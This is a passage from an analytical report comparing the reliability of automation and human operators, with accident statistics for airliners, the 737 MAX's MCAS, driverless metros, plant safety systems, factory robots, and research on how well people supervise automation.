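| Fourth | Fly-by-wire with envelope protection | A320, A350, 777, 787 | 0.04 | 2025 |

Airbus calculated the figures for the first two generations just before those jets became too rare to track. They describe flying in the 1970s and around 2000, when airports, training and air traffic control were different, so the drop from 2.45 to 0.04 can't measure the effect of automation. Over the same ten years, the third generation's rate is about three and a half times the fourth's.

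Airbus also reports how often accidents destroyed aircraft or damaged them beyond economic repair. The gap is wider on this measure, at 0.44 per million flights for the third generation and 0.10 for the fourth. But fatal accidents are the fairer measure, because an old aircraft is worth less and an airline will scrap it after damage that it would have repaired on a new one.

### The missing 787 crash

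Airbus's accident count omits the worst accident of 2025 because Airbus doesn't include an accident until investigators have classified it. On June 12, an Air India Boeing 787, a fourth-generation jet, crashed after taking off from Ahmedabad, killing 241 people on board and 19 on the ground. According to the preliminary findings described in AVweb's *Air India Final Report Expected To Be Delayed* (2026), both engines' fuel switches moved to "cutoff" about a second apart, and the cockpit recorder captured one pilot asking the other about it and the other saying he hadn't done it. Investigators had still not published a cause by December 2026, according to Eastern Eye's *Pilots' body says Air India crash jet suffered electrical failure in 2022* (2026).

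Including the crash would change the fourth-generation rate only slightly. Airbus's traffic figures suggest these jets made about 160 million flights from 2016 to 2025, so a rate of 0.04 per million flights implies about six fatal accidents. A seventh would raise the rate from about 0.038 to 0.044, and both round to 0.04. Airbus also gives a rate of 0.02, which excludes accidents that killed only people on the ground. That rate implies about three accidents, so a fourth would raise it by about a third.

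Omitting the crash has a larger effect on the number of deaths. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), which also omits it, counts 1,115 people killed aboard commercial jets from 2016 to 2025. Adding the 241 deaths from the crash would increase that total by 22%. The annual figures from IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, include the crash.

### Whether automation deserves the credit

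Airbus has a commercial interest in the comparison because its aircraft made 79% of flights by fourth-generation airliners in 2025. However, it credits regulation, safety culture and training as well as technology.

The grouping also affects the result. The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017 but counts as third-generation because it lacks full fly-by-wire controls with envelope protection. It had two fatal crashes in the ten-year period. If the fourth generation included the MAX's flights and crashes, as well as the 787 crash, the gap would narrow, but the third generation's rate would still be about two and a half times the fourth's.

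Another possibility is that safer airlines fly newer jets. IATA puts the jet accident rate for 2021 to 2025 at 5.37 per million flights for African airlines and 0.14 for those in North Asia, a 38-fold difference. These rates include non-fatal accidents, and the African rate is based on only about three accidents a year. Airlines on the register of IATA's safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, against 2.55 for the rest. Even if every fourth-generation jet belonged to an audited airline and every third-generation jet to an unaudited one, that difference would make the third-generation rate only 2.6 times the fourth-generation rate. Region could explain more, but Airbus doesn't break down the accident rates for each generation by region.

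Boeing's figures by aircraft type provide a closer comparison. They cover each type's whole life and count accidents that both killed someone and destroyed the aircraft.

| Aircraft | Generation | Fatal hull losses | Per million departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD-11 | Third | 6 | 1.86 |
| MD-80 and MD-90 | Third | 15 | 0.32 |
| 737-300, -400 and -500 | Third | 21 | 0.27 |
| 737-600 to -900 | Third | 11 | 0.08 |
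| 737 MAX | Third | 2 | 0.27 |
| Original A320 family | Fourth | 14 | 0.07 |
| A320neo family | Fourth | 1 | 0.04 |

The 737-600 to -900 and the original A320 family carry similar numbers of passengers on similar routes, but only the A320 has envelope protection. Their accident rates are almost the same. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the A320, because its record starts in 1988, about ten years before the newer 737's, and flying was more dangerous then. Even so, much of the gap between the generations seems to come from the older types in the third generation, such as the MD-11. Two of the three fatal accidents that Airbus counted in 2025 involved cargo jets more than 30 years old.

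### Accidents that a device targets

A decline in particular types of accident is better evidence of automation's effect than a decline in the overall accident rate. Improved training or air traffic control should make many kinds of accident rarer on old and new jets alike, whereas envelope protection should mainly prevent loss of control in flight, and only on the aircraft that have it.

Airbus's averages over the life of each generation fit this prediction. The rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents was 91% lower in the fourth generation than in the third, while the rate of runway excursions, in which an aircraft leaves the runway, was 60% lower. If better airlines and better training account for the whole 60% and reduced loss of control equally, they would have left 40% of the loss-of-control accidents. Only 9% remained, so something else removed more than three quarters of that 40%.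 The effect of envelope protection could be larger, because some newer jets also have systems that help prevent runway excursions.

Over the last ten years, third-generation jets had 0.06 fatal loss-of-control accidents per million flights, and fourth-generation jets had none. At the third generation's rate, the fourth generation's 160 million flights would have produced about ten such accidents. If the third generation's accidents include the two 737 MAX crashes, removing them still leaves an expected number of about seven, and the probability of seeing none by chance would be less than 1 in 1,000.

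Sorting accidents by cause takes judgement, however. Boeing classifies the 2019 crash of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX as a component failure, although the crew also lost control of the aircraft. The difference between the generations is large enough that classifying a few such accidents differently would not eliminate it.

The evidence on terrain warning is also strong, but it shows other improvements at work. Fatal flights into terrain were 87% rarer in the third generation than in the second. Over the last 20 years, the share of flights by aircraft with flight management and terrain warning rose from 68% to 99%, and the rate of these accidents fell by 94%. If the equipment reduces the risk by 87%, the expected rates relative to an unequipped aircraft are

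start: 0.32 + 0.68 × 0.13 = 0.41

end: 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.13 = 0.14

The spread of the equipment would therefore explain a fall of about 66%. Better maps, training and landing procedures may account for the rest. The 87% figure may overstate the effect of the equipment, since second-generation jets did much of their flying in earlier, more dangerous decades.

### The 737 MAX

New automation can also make a mature aircraft more dangerous. Boeing's 737 had been carrying passengers for almost 50 years when the MAX version entered service. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. *Case Study Lion Air 610* (Albright, 2019), a pilot's analysis of the first MAX crash, explains that Boeing wanted to correct this without having to certify a new type of aircraft or give pilots extra training. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics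 Augmentation System (MCAS).

MCAS was meant to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s. It used a sensor on the side of the fuselage to measure the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle was too high, the software moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time, so a single bad reading could trigger it. An automatic landing system with three channels would have rejected that reading because it differed from the other two.

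The failure on Lion Air flight 610 began in 2017, when a Florida company, Xtra Aerospace, miscalibrated an angle-of-attack sensor while refurbishing it (*Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash*, Los Angeles Times, 2019). Lion Air fitted the sensor to the aircraft, a Boeing 737 MAX, the day before the crash. Its reading differed by 21 degrees from that of the sensor on the other side (*737 Max crash report finds blame*, Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, 2019).

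The crew on the next flight encountered the fault, used an emergency checklist to stop the stabiliser and landed safely. But they didn't record in the aircraft's log that they had used the checklist or that the stall warning had kept going. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* lists this omission among the nine contributing factors in the Indonesian investigators' final report. The investigators concluded that the airline should have grounded the aircraft.

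On October 29, 2018, the aircraft took off from Jakarta with a different crew. The false reading triggered MCAS, which pushed the nose down. Each time the pilots used their own switches to raise it, the software paused and then pushed it down again, until the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. According to HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*, the pilots couldn't have recognised MCAS from their training, because neither the training nor the flight manual mentioned it.

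Boeing had relied on the pilots as the backup. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing followed regulators' guidance and assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds, but it did not examine what would happen if MCAS activated wrongly several times in a row. On that basis, Boeing rated the hazard as "major", well below "catastrophic", the class for failures that regulators allow only about once in a billion flight hours.

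A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, killing 157 people, after another false reading triggered MCAS. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft. Boeing changed the software to compare both sensors before acting, as World of Aviation reports, and limited it to one activation each time the angle rises too high.

Albright worries that blaming the design will distract from the need for better pilot training. The earlier crew's safe landing gives that argument some support, since it shows that people could stop the failure. But if a system depends on every crew diagnosing an unfamiliar fault within seconds, eventually a crew won't diagnose it in time.

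The MAX's later record also fits the pattern of reliability growth. Both fatal hull losses came within two years of its entry into service, and Boeing's figures show none since it returned to service. Its cumulative rate of 0.27 per million departures includes those two losses, so it overstates the current rate.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

An airliner's terrain warning relies on the pilot to pull up, but the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) can do so itself. It predicts the aircraft's path over a digital map and calculates the last moment at which a hard pull-up would still clear the ground. If the pilot hasn't acted by then, the software rolls the wings level and pulls up. The system works even if the pilot is unconscious, and Defence Blog notes that the pilot can override it.

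In May 2016, an F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system saved a student pilot in Arizona who had passed out during a hard turn. The jet fell from about 17,000 feet while the instructor, flying another aircraft, told the student to pull up. Fighter Sweep reports that the automatic recovery began at 8,760 feet and 652 knots. The event lasted just under 30 seconds, and many pilots who black out need longer to recover.

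The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Before the Air Force fitted it widely, the system was projected to save 14 aircraft and 10 people over the remaining life of the F-16, according to DefenceTalk. The laboratory attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to controlled flight into terrain and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of those, or about 74% of all F-16 deaths.

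These saves are some of the most direct examples of a machine outperforming a person at a flying task, because in several cases the pilot was unable to fly at all. In others, someone has to judge whether the pilot would have recovered unaided. The count of saves also doesn't measure how often the system failed to act or pulled up unnecessarily. Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 test flights without a failure, but that result is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1 in 560 pull-ups.

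Auto GCAS and MCAS both move the controls without a command from the pilot, but their false activations have different consequences. Auto GCAS does not activate until a crash is seconds away, and an unnecessary activation usually makes the aircraft climb. A false activation of MCAS could push an airliner towards the ground soon after take-off.

### Emergency autoland

Airliners' automatic landing systems need pilots to choose the airport, set up the approach and lower the wheels. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, designed its Autoland system for small planes whose only pilot has collapsed. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start automatically. It chooses an airport, announces the emergency by radio, flies to the airport, lands and shuts down the engines. US regulators first certified it in 2020, and more than 1,700 aircraft now have it, according to King Air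 Magazine.

Garmin Autoland was first used in a real emergency on December 20, 2025, when a twin-engine Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet over Colorado. FLYING's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test* reports that the system activated automatically. Both pilots were conscious but chose to let it continue because the flying conditions were complex. The plane landed safely near Denver. *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (Thurber, 2025) reports that a crew flew the plane to Oklahoma City at 11,000 feet the next day.

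The landing proved that Autoland can work outside tests, but one success is very weak evidence of how often it will, since a system that failed half the time would have had an even chance of succeeding. The pilots could also have taken over, so it isn't clear that Autoland saved anyone. Real emergencies are so rare that only this one occurred in five years of use in a growing fleet.

### Why airliners still carry two pilots

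European rules require at least two pilots on large airliners. Since 2021 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has studied whether one could be enough. The more modest of two proposals would leave one pilot at the controls during the cruise while the other rests. The second proposal would have only one pilot on board for the whole flight.

A research consortium led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre ran workshops, surveys and simulator experiments. EASA concluded in June 2025 that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that having one pilot at the controls during cruise would be as safe as having two. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports the same conclusion about one-pilot crews. EASA did not calculate how many more accidents a single pilot would have. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots and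 has an interest in protecting their jobs, welcomed the finding as a clear result, according to FLYER.

EASA names five problems with having only one pilot at the controls. The pilot may become incapacitated without anyone noticing, or become drowsy with nobody to talk to. A resting pilot woken by an alarm may think slowly for some minutes, which researchers call sleep inertia. A lone pilot also has no colleague to cross-check settings and decisions, and can't leave the controls to use the toilet.

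Emergency autoland could help with the first problem, but it would have to be extremely reliable. Suppose a lone pilot became incapacitated on one flight in a million and the automatic landing worked 99% of the time. The failures would add 0.01 fatal accidents per million flights, a quarter of the current rate of 0.04 for fourth-generation airliners. Showing with 95% confidence that the system works at least 99% of the time would take about 300 emergency landings without a failure. Autoland also can't replace cross-checking, because it wouldn't activate when a conscious pilot enters the wrong altitude.

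EASA has delayed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030, according to Mexico Business News' *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (2025). In the meantime, it wants manufacturers to develop "smart cockpits" that reduce workload and monitor whether pilots are alert. Airlines would first use them with two pilots, so that EASA could collect evidence while a second pilot was still there to catch failures.

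## Trains, factories and process plants

Metro trains have run without staff on board since the early 1980s, though airliners still carry pilots. Automatic systems shut down chemical plants and nuclear reactors faster than an operator could, and robots have welded car bodies for more than half a century. In all these industries, engineers also changed the surroundings or the task to suit the machines, so the results are not due to the machines alone.

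### Removing the driver from a metro

An international standard grades metro automation from 0 to 4. At grade 2, a computer drives the train between stations while a driver works the doors, authorises departure and watches the track. At grade 4, the train needs no staff on board. In 2024, France had 14 metro lines at grade 4, 13 at grade 2 and four driven by hand, according to *Rapport annuel 2024* (Fasquel, 2025), from the French state's safety agency for guided transport. Comparing the driverless lines with the rest therefore mostly means comparing two kinds of computer-driven train.

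On a modern driverless line, each train reports its position by radio. The control system works out how far the train can go without reaching the one ahead, and the train brakes automatically before it passes that point. Unlike a driverless car, the train doesn't need to recognise other vehicles by sight. A closed track also has no junctions with road traffic, so passengers are the main source of unexpected events.

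Paris opened line 14 without drivers in 1998. The operator, RATP, then converted line 1, which dates from 1900, without closing it. Rail Engineer reports that workers reinforced and raised the platforms and installed doors along their edges, and the new trains had to stop exactly in line with the doors. Cameras in every car send pictures to a control room. If a passenger sets off an alarm between stations, a moving train continues to the next station, where staff can reach it more easily.

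The conversion cost €600 million, including €400 million for new trains. The first eight driverless trains carried passengers in November 2011, running between older trains that still had drivers. Engineers resolved the early technical faults in about two weeks. Railway Gazette reports that the next conversion, of line 4, cost €480 million and that RATP's chief executive said it was more challenging than line 1.

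Before Paris metro line 1 was automated, people on the track and passengers blocking doors caused 72% of its delays, according to Intelligent Transport's *The automation of Paris subway line 1 contributes to on-going modernisation*. Platform doors help keep people off the track. In 2024, French operators recorded 4,280 deliberate intrusions onto tracks without platform doors and 79 onto tracks with them. A rough estimate from passenger numbers suggests that intrusions were at least 20 times as frequent per trip where there were no doors. But the doors add 4 to 15 seconds to each stop, according to *Operational impacts of platform doors in metros* by Barron, Canavan and colleagues.

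### Punctuality

Île-de-France Mobilités' *Les résultats de ponctualité des lignes* (2026) gives the peak-hour performance of each Paris metro line from January to April 2026.

| Paris metro lines | Driver | Planned peak service delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4 and 14 | No | 100% |
| 5 and 9 | Yes | 100% |
| 2 | Yes | 98.1% |
| 6 | Yes | 90.2% |
| 12 | Yes | 89.1% |
| 13 | Yes | 87.1% |
| Average of all 11 lines with drivers | Yes | 94.2% |

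According to RATP's *Behind-the-scenes Passengers Service*, the measure compares the distance trains covered with the distance planned. It therefore doesn't show how long passengers waited. The driverless lines reached 100% without easy timetables. Line 14 schedules 42 trains an hour at its busiest, compared with 36 on line 13.

Lines 5 and 9 show that a line with drivers can do as well as a driverless one. The driverless lines also have newer equipment and platform doors, which would help a line with drivers too. Paris plans to convert line 13 to grade 4, which will provide a better test because the line can be compared with its own earlier record. For metros in general, *Impacts of Unattended Train Operations on Productivity and Efficiency in Metropolitan Railways* (Cohen, Barron and colleagues, 2015) concluded only that limited data suggested automated lines were more reliable.

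Copenhagen's metro, which has never had drivers, provides some evidence of improvement with age. It ran 98.7% of planned departures in 2014, according to its operator, Metro Service, and 99.3% in 2025 (Metroselskabet's *Operational stability of the Copenhagen Metro*, 2025). The share of missed departures fell by almost half, although the network had gained new lines. The 2025 figure excludes cancellations for planned track work. In January 2026 the two older lines ran only 98.4% of planned departures after signal, train and weather problems, while the newer lines reached 99.9% on 22 days (Metroselskabet's *Board meeting*).

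Automation can make delays rarer but longer. In line 1's first months, delays from the automatic system were very rare but generally long, as Île-de-France Mobilités' *L’opération d’automatisation de la ligne 1* (2012) reports. Three incidents that Fasquel describes fit this pattern:

- In Toulouse in February 2024, a train missed a station and a passenger pulled an evacuation handle. More than 1,000 people had to leave eight trains between stations.
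- In Lille that December, a computer failure led to the evacuation of eight trains, about a month after the line received a new control system.
- In Rennes, line B closed for more than five months after an incident involving its guidance system in January 2024. It had reopened only two weeks earlier after a previous closure.

Nobody was hurt in Rennes, but a driver would not have kept the line open. Fasquel also reports that staff have had to take manual control of driverless trains more often since 2020. Likely reasons include ageing systems and early faults in new ones. The average reliability of installed systems can therefore fall while the technology matures.

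### Deaths and collisions

Fasquel describes four deaths on the French metro in 2024, excluding suicides. All four happened in Paris on lines with drivers and no platform doors. Lines with drivers carry 57% of metro trips, so if every trip were equally risky, the chance of all four deaths happening on lines with drivers would be about 10%. Most of the victims fell in front of arriving trains. In at least two cases the driver braked immediately but could not stop in time, which suggests that a barrier would have helped more than faster reactions.

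Drivers make dangerous mistakes. In October 2024 a woman's coat and skirt caught in the doors of a train on line 11, and the driver departed without making the required check. Passengers stopped the train with the emergency handles. Drivers have also passed red signals more often over the past decade, partly because operators have recruited many inexperienced drivers. Automatic brakes usually stop the train before it reaches danger.

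Falls inside trains cause far more injuries, and accounted for 403 of the 582 people hurt or killed in 2024. Among rubber-tyred metros, which brake harder than steel-wheeled ones, passengers fall less often on driverless lines than on lines with drivers. These lines are more alike than those in most comparisons, but Fasquel warns that lines differ too much for a safety ranking to make sense.

French metros and the connected suburban lines had six collisions between trains from 2015 to 2024, about one per 100 million miles, and none caused an injury. The published count doesn't separate driverless trains from the others. Serious collisions have happened elsewhere. In June 2019 a driverless train in Yokohama left a terminus in the wrong direction and hit the buffers, injuring more than a dozen people. A wire that carried the direction command to the motors had broken, and the control system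 did not detect that the motors were still set for the old direction. In Kuala Lumpur in May 2021, a driver was manually driving an empty train on a normally driverless line, and the automatic system could not fully protect the line with that train out of its control. He set off the wrong way and hit a train full of passengers, injuring more than 200.

### How a protection system stops a plant

A chemical plant usually has a control system that keeps pressures and temperatures steady, and a separate protection system that acts only when one of them passes a limit. A sensor measures the pressure in a tank, and a logic unit compares it with the limit. If the pressure is too high, the unit cuts power to a valve and a spring closes it. Engineers call this a trip. The valve needs power to stay open, so it also closes if the plant loses power. Similarly, many nuclear reactors have control rods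 that drop into the core when their magnets lose power.

The standard for such systems, IEC 61508, sorts them into four safety integrity levels (SILs) by the probability that they fail when needed. Analysts combine these probabilities with those for other safeguards, including a person who responds to an alarm. They commonly assume that this person fails one time in ten, a probability of 0.1. The table compares the four levels with this figure and the modelled human figures from earlier in the report.

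| Safeguard | Probability of failing when needed |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 system | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| SIL 2 system | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| SIL 3 system | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| SIL 4 system | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |
| Operator's response to an alarm, common allowance | 0.1 |
| Operator's response when ten alarms sound at once (Bell and Swain) | 0.05 |
| Control-room staff with 30 minutes (Nespoli and Ditali) | 0.001 to 0.01 |
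| Control-room staff with 15 minutes (Nespoli and Ditali) | 0.05 |
| Control-room staff with less than a minute (Nespoli and Ditali) | 1 |

People can be as reliable as an automatic system rated at safety integrity level (SIL) 2 if they have half an hour to think, but when there is less than a minute, only the automatic system offers any protection.

The levels measure only part of what makes a system safe. Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* divides the requirements into what the protection system must do and how likely it must be to do it. A SIL covers the second. If engineers set the pressure limit too high, a SIL 4 system will reliably act too late, much as the Mars Polar Lander's software correctly followed a bad specification.

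Shutting down also does not always make a plant safe. The three reactors running at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011 shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but their fuel kept producing heat. The tsunami then flooded the backup generators that powered the cooling, and all three cores melted.

### Two votes out of three

A single pressure sensor can miss a dangerous pressure, or it can indicate one that isn't there and shut down the plant unnecessarily. Many plants therefore use three sensors and shut down when at least two indicate a dangerous pressure.

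Suppose each sensor stops working without anyone noticing at a rate λ of 0.02 a year, or once in 50 years, and staff test it every year (T = 1). A sensor that fails between tests has been out of action for half the interval on average, so the probability that a single sensor is not working when needed is

λT / 2 = 0.02 / 2 = 0.01

With three sensors, two must be out of action together. The first failure comes at a rate of 3λ, since any of the three can fail, and lasts T/2 on average. One of the other two then fails at a rate of 2λ. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, give the average time that both are then out of action as T/3. Multiplying these together gives

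3λ × T/2 × 2λ × T/3 = (λT)² = 0.0004

This assumes that the sensors fail independently. But the same maintenance worker may calibrate all three wrongly, or the same dirt may block them. Suppose a share β of failures, here 10%, disables all three at once. The probability becomes

β × λT/2 + ((1 − β) × λT)² = 0.001 + 0.0003 = 0.0013

This is a simplified form of the equation in the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024). It leaves out repair times and failures that the system detects itself. Common-cause failures more than triple the probability of failure and move the sensors from the SIL 3 range to SIL 2. Adding a fourth identical sensor would barely help, because common-cause failures contribute 0.001 however many sensors there are. Using different types of sensor can reduce that contribution.

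The next table also includes false trips, assuming each sensor falsely reports danger once in ten years, staff replace it within a day, and 10% of false reports affect all the sensors.

| Sensors | Fails when needed, no shared failures | Fails when needed, 10% shared | False trips per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.01 | 0.01 | 10 |
| Two, either can trip the plant | 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 19 |
| Three, two must agree | 0.0004 | 0.0013 | 1 |

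Two sensors that can each trip the plant are slightly safer than three that vote, but they cause 19 times as many false trips. This comparison covers only the sensors. If the valve has a 0.01 chance of sticking, the whole system fails about once in 90 demands, and better sensors could reduce that failure rate only slightly.

### Robots in factories

An industrial robot arm typically returns to the same point to within a tenth of a millimetre or better, thousands of times a day. This makes it well suited to welding car bodies, where a fixture holds each panel in the same place. But repeatability does not guarantee a low defect rate, because a robot with a worn welding tip or a misplaced panel makes the same bad weld until someone notices.

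People are much less consistent at inspection, where attention matters more than skill. In a 2012 review for Sandia National Laboratories, Judi See put the typical error rate in visual inspection at 20% to 30%. A camera system doesn't get tired, but it has to recognise defects that may look different from those its designers anticipated.

Robots also appear to make factories safer for workers. *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) compared areas of the United States where industries had adopted robots to different degrees. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure to robots lowered injuries by about 1.2 per 100 workers a year. In an earlier version of the paper, the estimated fall was 16% overall and 28% in manufacturing, with no effect in sectors less exposed to robots. This pattern makes it more likely that robots caused the fall.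 Areas with more robots also had more drug- or alcohol-related deaths and more mental health problems, so the overall effect on workers' health is less clear.

In European industries from 2011 to 2019, increased robot adoption was associated with 4.3% lower death rates and 3.2% lower injury rates, according to *Do robots save lives and prevent workplace injuries?*, on the website of the IFR, the robot industry's federation. The gains may not extend to every country, judging by the title of Social Europe's *Robots Boost Workplace Safety, But Only in High-tech and Well-protected Economies*. Injury rates also can't show whether robots make fewer mistakes than people, because the rates can fall simply when a robot takes over the dangerous part of a job.

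### Tesla puts people back

In 2018 Tesla tried to automate much more of its Model 3 production, including final assembly, which carmakers usually leave to people. It aimed to build 5,000 cars a week but was making fewer than half that many, according to IMD's *Tesla's problem*. The company removed what its chief executive, Elon Musk, called a "crazy, complex network of conveyor belts" (Gardner Business Media, *Tesla Dials Back on Factory Automation*). That April, Musk admitted that "excessive automation" was a mistake and turned back to human workers (Korosec, 2018, *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits 'Humans Are Underrated'*).

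One Tesla machine was meant to pick up soft fibreglass mats and place them on battery packs. Musk told investors in May 2018 that it kept failing because robots are bad at picking up fluff. Tesla then tested cars without the mats, found no difference in noise, and dropped the part. A worker can handle a limp or slightly misplaced part that nobody planned for, but Tesla's engineers had to foresee each variation, and the car was new, with parts and production steps that were still changing.

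Tesla reached 5,000 cars a week at the end of June, after adding an assembly line, housed in a tent, that relied more on people. Business Standard describes robots as one factor among several in the delay. Musk's admission is not evidence against using robots for welding, which Tesla continued to do.

### A robot that fails 4% of the time

General-purpose robots are meant to handle the variation that Tesla's machines could not. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reported that a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts with 96% success. At one part a minute, the robot would handle 480 parts in an eight-hour shift and fail about 19 times, or once every 25 minutes. To have an even chance of completing a shift without a failure, it would need a success rate of about 99.86%.

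A close comparison with humans would need people packing the same parts under the same definition of failure. As a rough guide, Kelly and Boring's range for ordinary human performance, one error in 100 to one in 1,000, implies between about five errors per shift and one every two shifts. The robot's failure rate is 4 to 40 times higher. People also correct many of their own errors, while a person may have to step in when a robot fails. Whether that matters depends on the type of failure. A dropped part delays packing by a few seconds, but a wrong part in a box can stop a production line.

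The robot's success rate is much lower on broader tasks. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that the previous model, released in July 2026, succeeded 76.3% of the time when picking objects from a shelf, 68.4% from a table and 45.7% from the floor. With a different robotic hand, it succeeded 92% of the time at unscrewing a light bulb but only 36% of the time at screwing one in. The rise to 96% in four months may reflect a better model, a narrower task or both.

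### Conditions behind the successes

The most successful of these systems work in surroundings designed for them. Platform doors keep passengers off the track, and fixtures hold car panels still. On driverless lines without platform doors, sensors along the track can detect an intruder and stop the trains. A robotaxi company can choose its streets, but it can't rebuild them or keep pedestrians off them.

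These systems also have a safe state they can fall back to when something goes wrong. A metro train can stop, and a chemical plant can shut down. When a train stops, its passengers may have to walk through a tunnel, and the French safety agency STRMTG is studying mass evacuations partly because automatic metros often stop this way. An airliner can't stop in mid-air, and a car that stops on a freeway or in front of an ambulance may create a new danger.

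Frequent feedback lets engineers find faults early. When trains run 85 seconds apart in both directions, they make about 2,100 stops an hour at line 1's 25 stations, so a fault that affects one stop in 10,000 would appear about every five hours. A protection system may wait years for a real emergency, so engineers have to test the system to get feedback. In the voting example, testing the three sensors twice a year instead of once lowers the probability of failure from 0.0013 to 0.0006, enough to return them to the SIL 3 range despite the shared failures.

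The task is also narrow, since a protection system makes one decision and a metro train follows one track. Tesla's problems began when it extended automation from welding to the many different movements of final assembly. Even on lines suited to automation, operators may keep staff for the remaining tasks. RATP placed teams every four or five stations on line 1 to help stranded trains, and Community of Metros reports that some metros carry attendants on every train although the trains can run without them.

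Packing car parts in a factory nearly meets all four conditions, so the humanoid robot's failure rate there could fall quickly with practice. The same robot's work in a private home would meet fewer of them, because every home is different and stopping is not always safe, for example when the robot is carrying a pan of hot oil.

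## People as supervisors and backups

Where engineers cannot automate a whole task, people do the rest. Metro operators keep staff near driverless lines to help stranded trains, and airline pilots take over when an autopilot disconnects. These people have to notice that the machine has failed and then do its work. Both become harder as the machine improves, because they see fewer failures and have fewer chances to practise.

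### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, observed that designers of process plants and aircraft automate jobs because they think people are unreliable, but can automate only the parts they know how to specify. The operator keeps the rest, which includes the hardest parts.

Physical skills fade without use, so an expert plant operator who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a novice when taking over. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes the process swing around the target. The takeover also comes when something is wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled plants by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, which someone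 who takes over suddenly cannot do. The first automated plants relied on former manual operators, and she worried that the next generation would never acquire their skills.

Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. An alarm can alert operators to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

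The most reliable automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice at taking over. Suppose a car needs its driver to take over once every 10,000 miles. Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year gets practice about every nine months. If engineers cut the failure rate to one per million miles, the same driver gets practice about once every 77 years.

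### When a better machine makes a safer pair

Suppose the automation makes *f* errors per million miles that would each cause a crash if nobody stepped in, and the driver misses a share *m* of them. Ignoring any crashes that the driver causes by stepping in wrongly, the pair's crash rate is

f × m

If *m* stays constant, a machine with a tenth of the errors gives a pair with a tenth of the crashes. But drivers may miss a larger share as errors become rarer. A simple way to model this is

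m = c × f^(−b)

where *c* sets the starting level and *b* measures how quickly the miss rate rises. The pair's crash rate is then c × f^(1−b). It falls as the machine improves if *b* is below 1, stalls if *b* is 1, and rises if *b* is above 1.

An experiment on visual search gives a rough value for *b*. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images resembling baggage scans. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Making the tools 50 times rarer multiplied the miss rate by 4.3, so *b* was ln(4.3) / ln(50), or about 0.37.

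This table assumes that the driver misses 5% of errors when there are 100 per million miles. The last three columns give the pair's crashes per million miles.

| Machine errors per million miles | Miss rate stays at 5% | b = 0.37 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.065 | 0.1 |

With *b* at 0.37, a machine that is ten times better makes the pair about four times safer. With *b* at 1, the pair stays at 5 errors per million miles until the machine's own error rate falls to 5. By then the driver misses every error, so the pair improves as fast as the machine does. Unaided drivers have about 4 crashes per million miles, counting unreported ones, so the pair is still worse than a driver alone after the machine has become 20 times better. The 0.37 figure comes from people looking for tools in pictures, which is a different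 task from supervising a car, so it is only a guide to how attention might decline on the road.

### Experiments on watching and taking over

In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested how well people monitor automation. Volunteers in a simulated cockpit steered and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the engine gauges, and they were supposed to catch any faults it missed. The automation's reliability stayed high or low for some volunteers and switched between the two every ten minutes for others. Volunteers caught about a third of the missed faults when reliability was constant and about 82% when it changed. When the gauges were their only task, volunteers caught faults efficiently in every condition. Those in the constant-reliability group could therefore see the faults, but had turned their attention to other work once the automation seemed predictable.

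In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied how well people take over when automation fails. Volunteers made navigation decisions with a computer program that, depending on the condition, did anything from offering suggestions to making the decision. When the program failed, people who had left more of the decision to it took longer to decide and understood the situation less well. These effects were smaller for people who had still been choosing for themselves.

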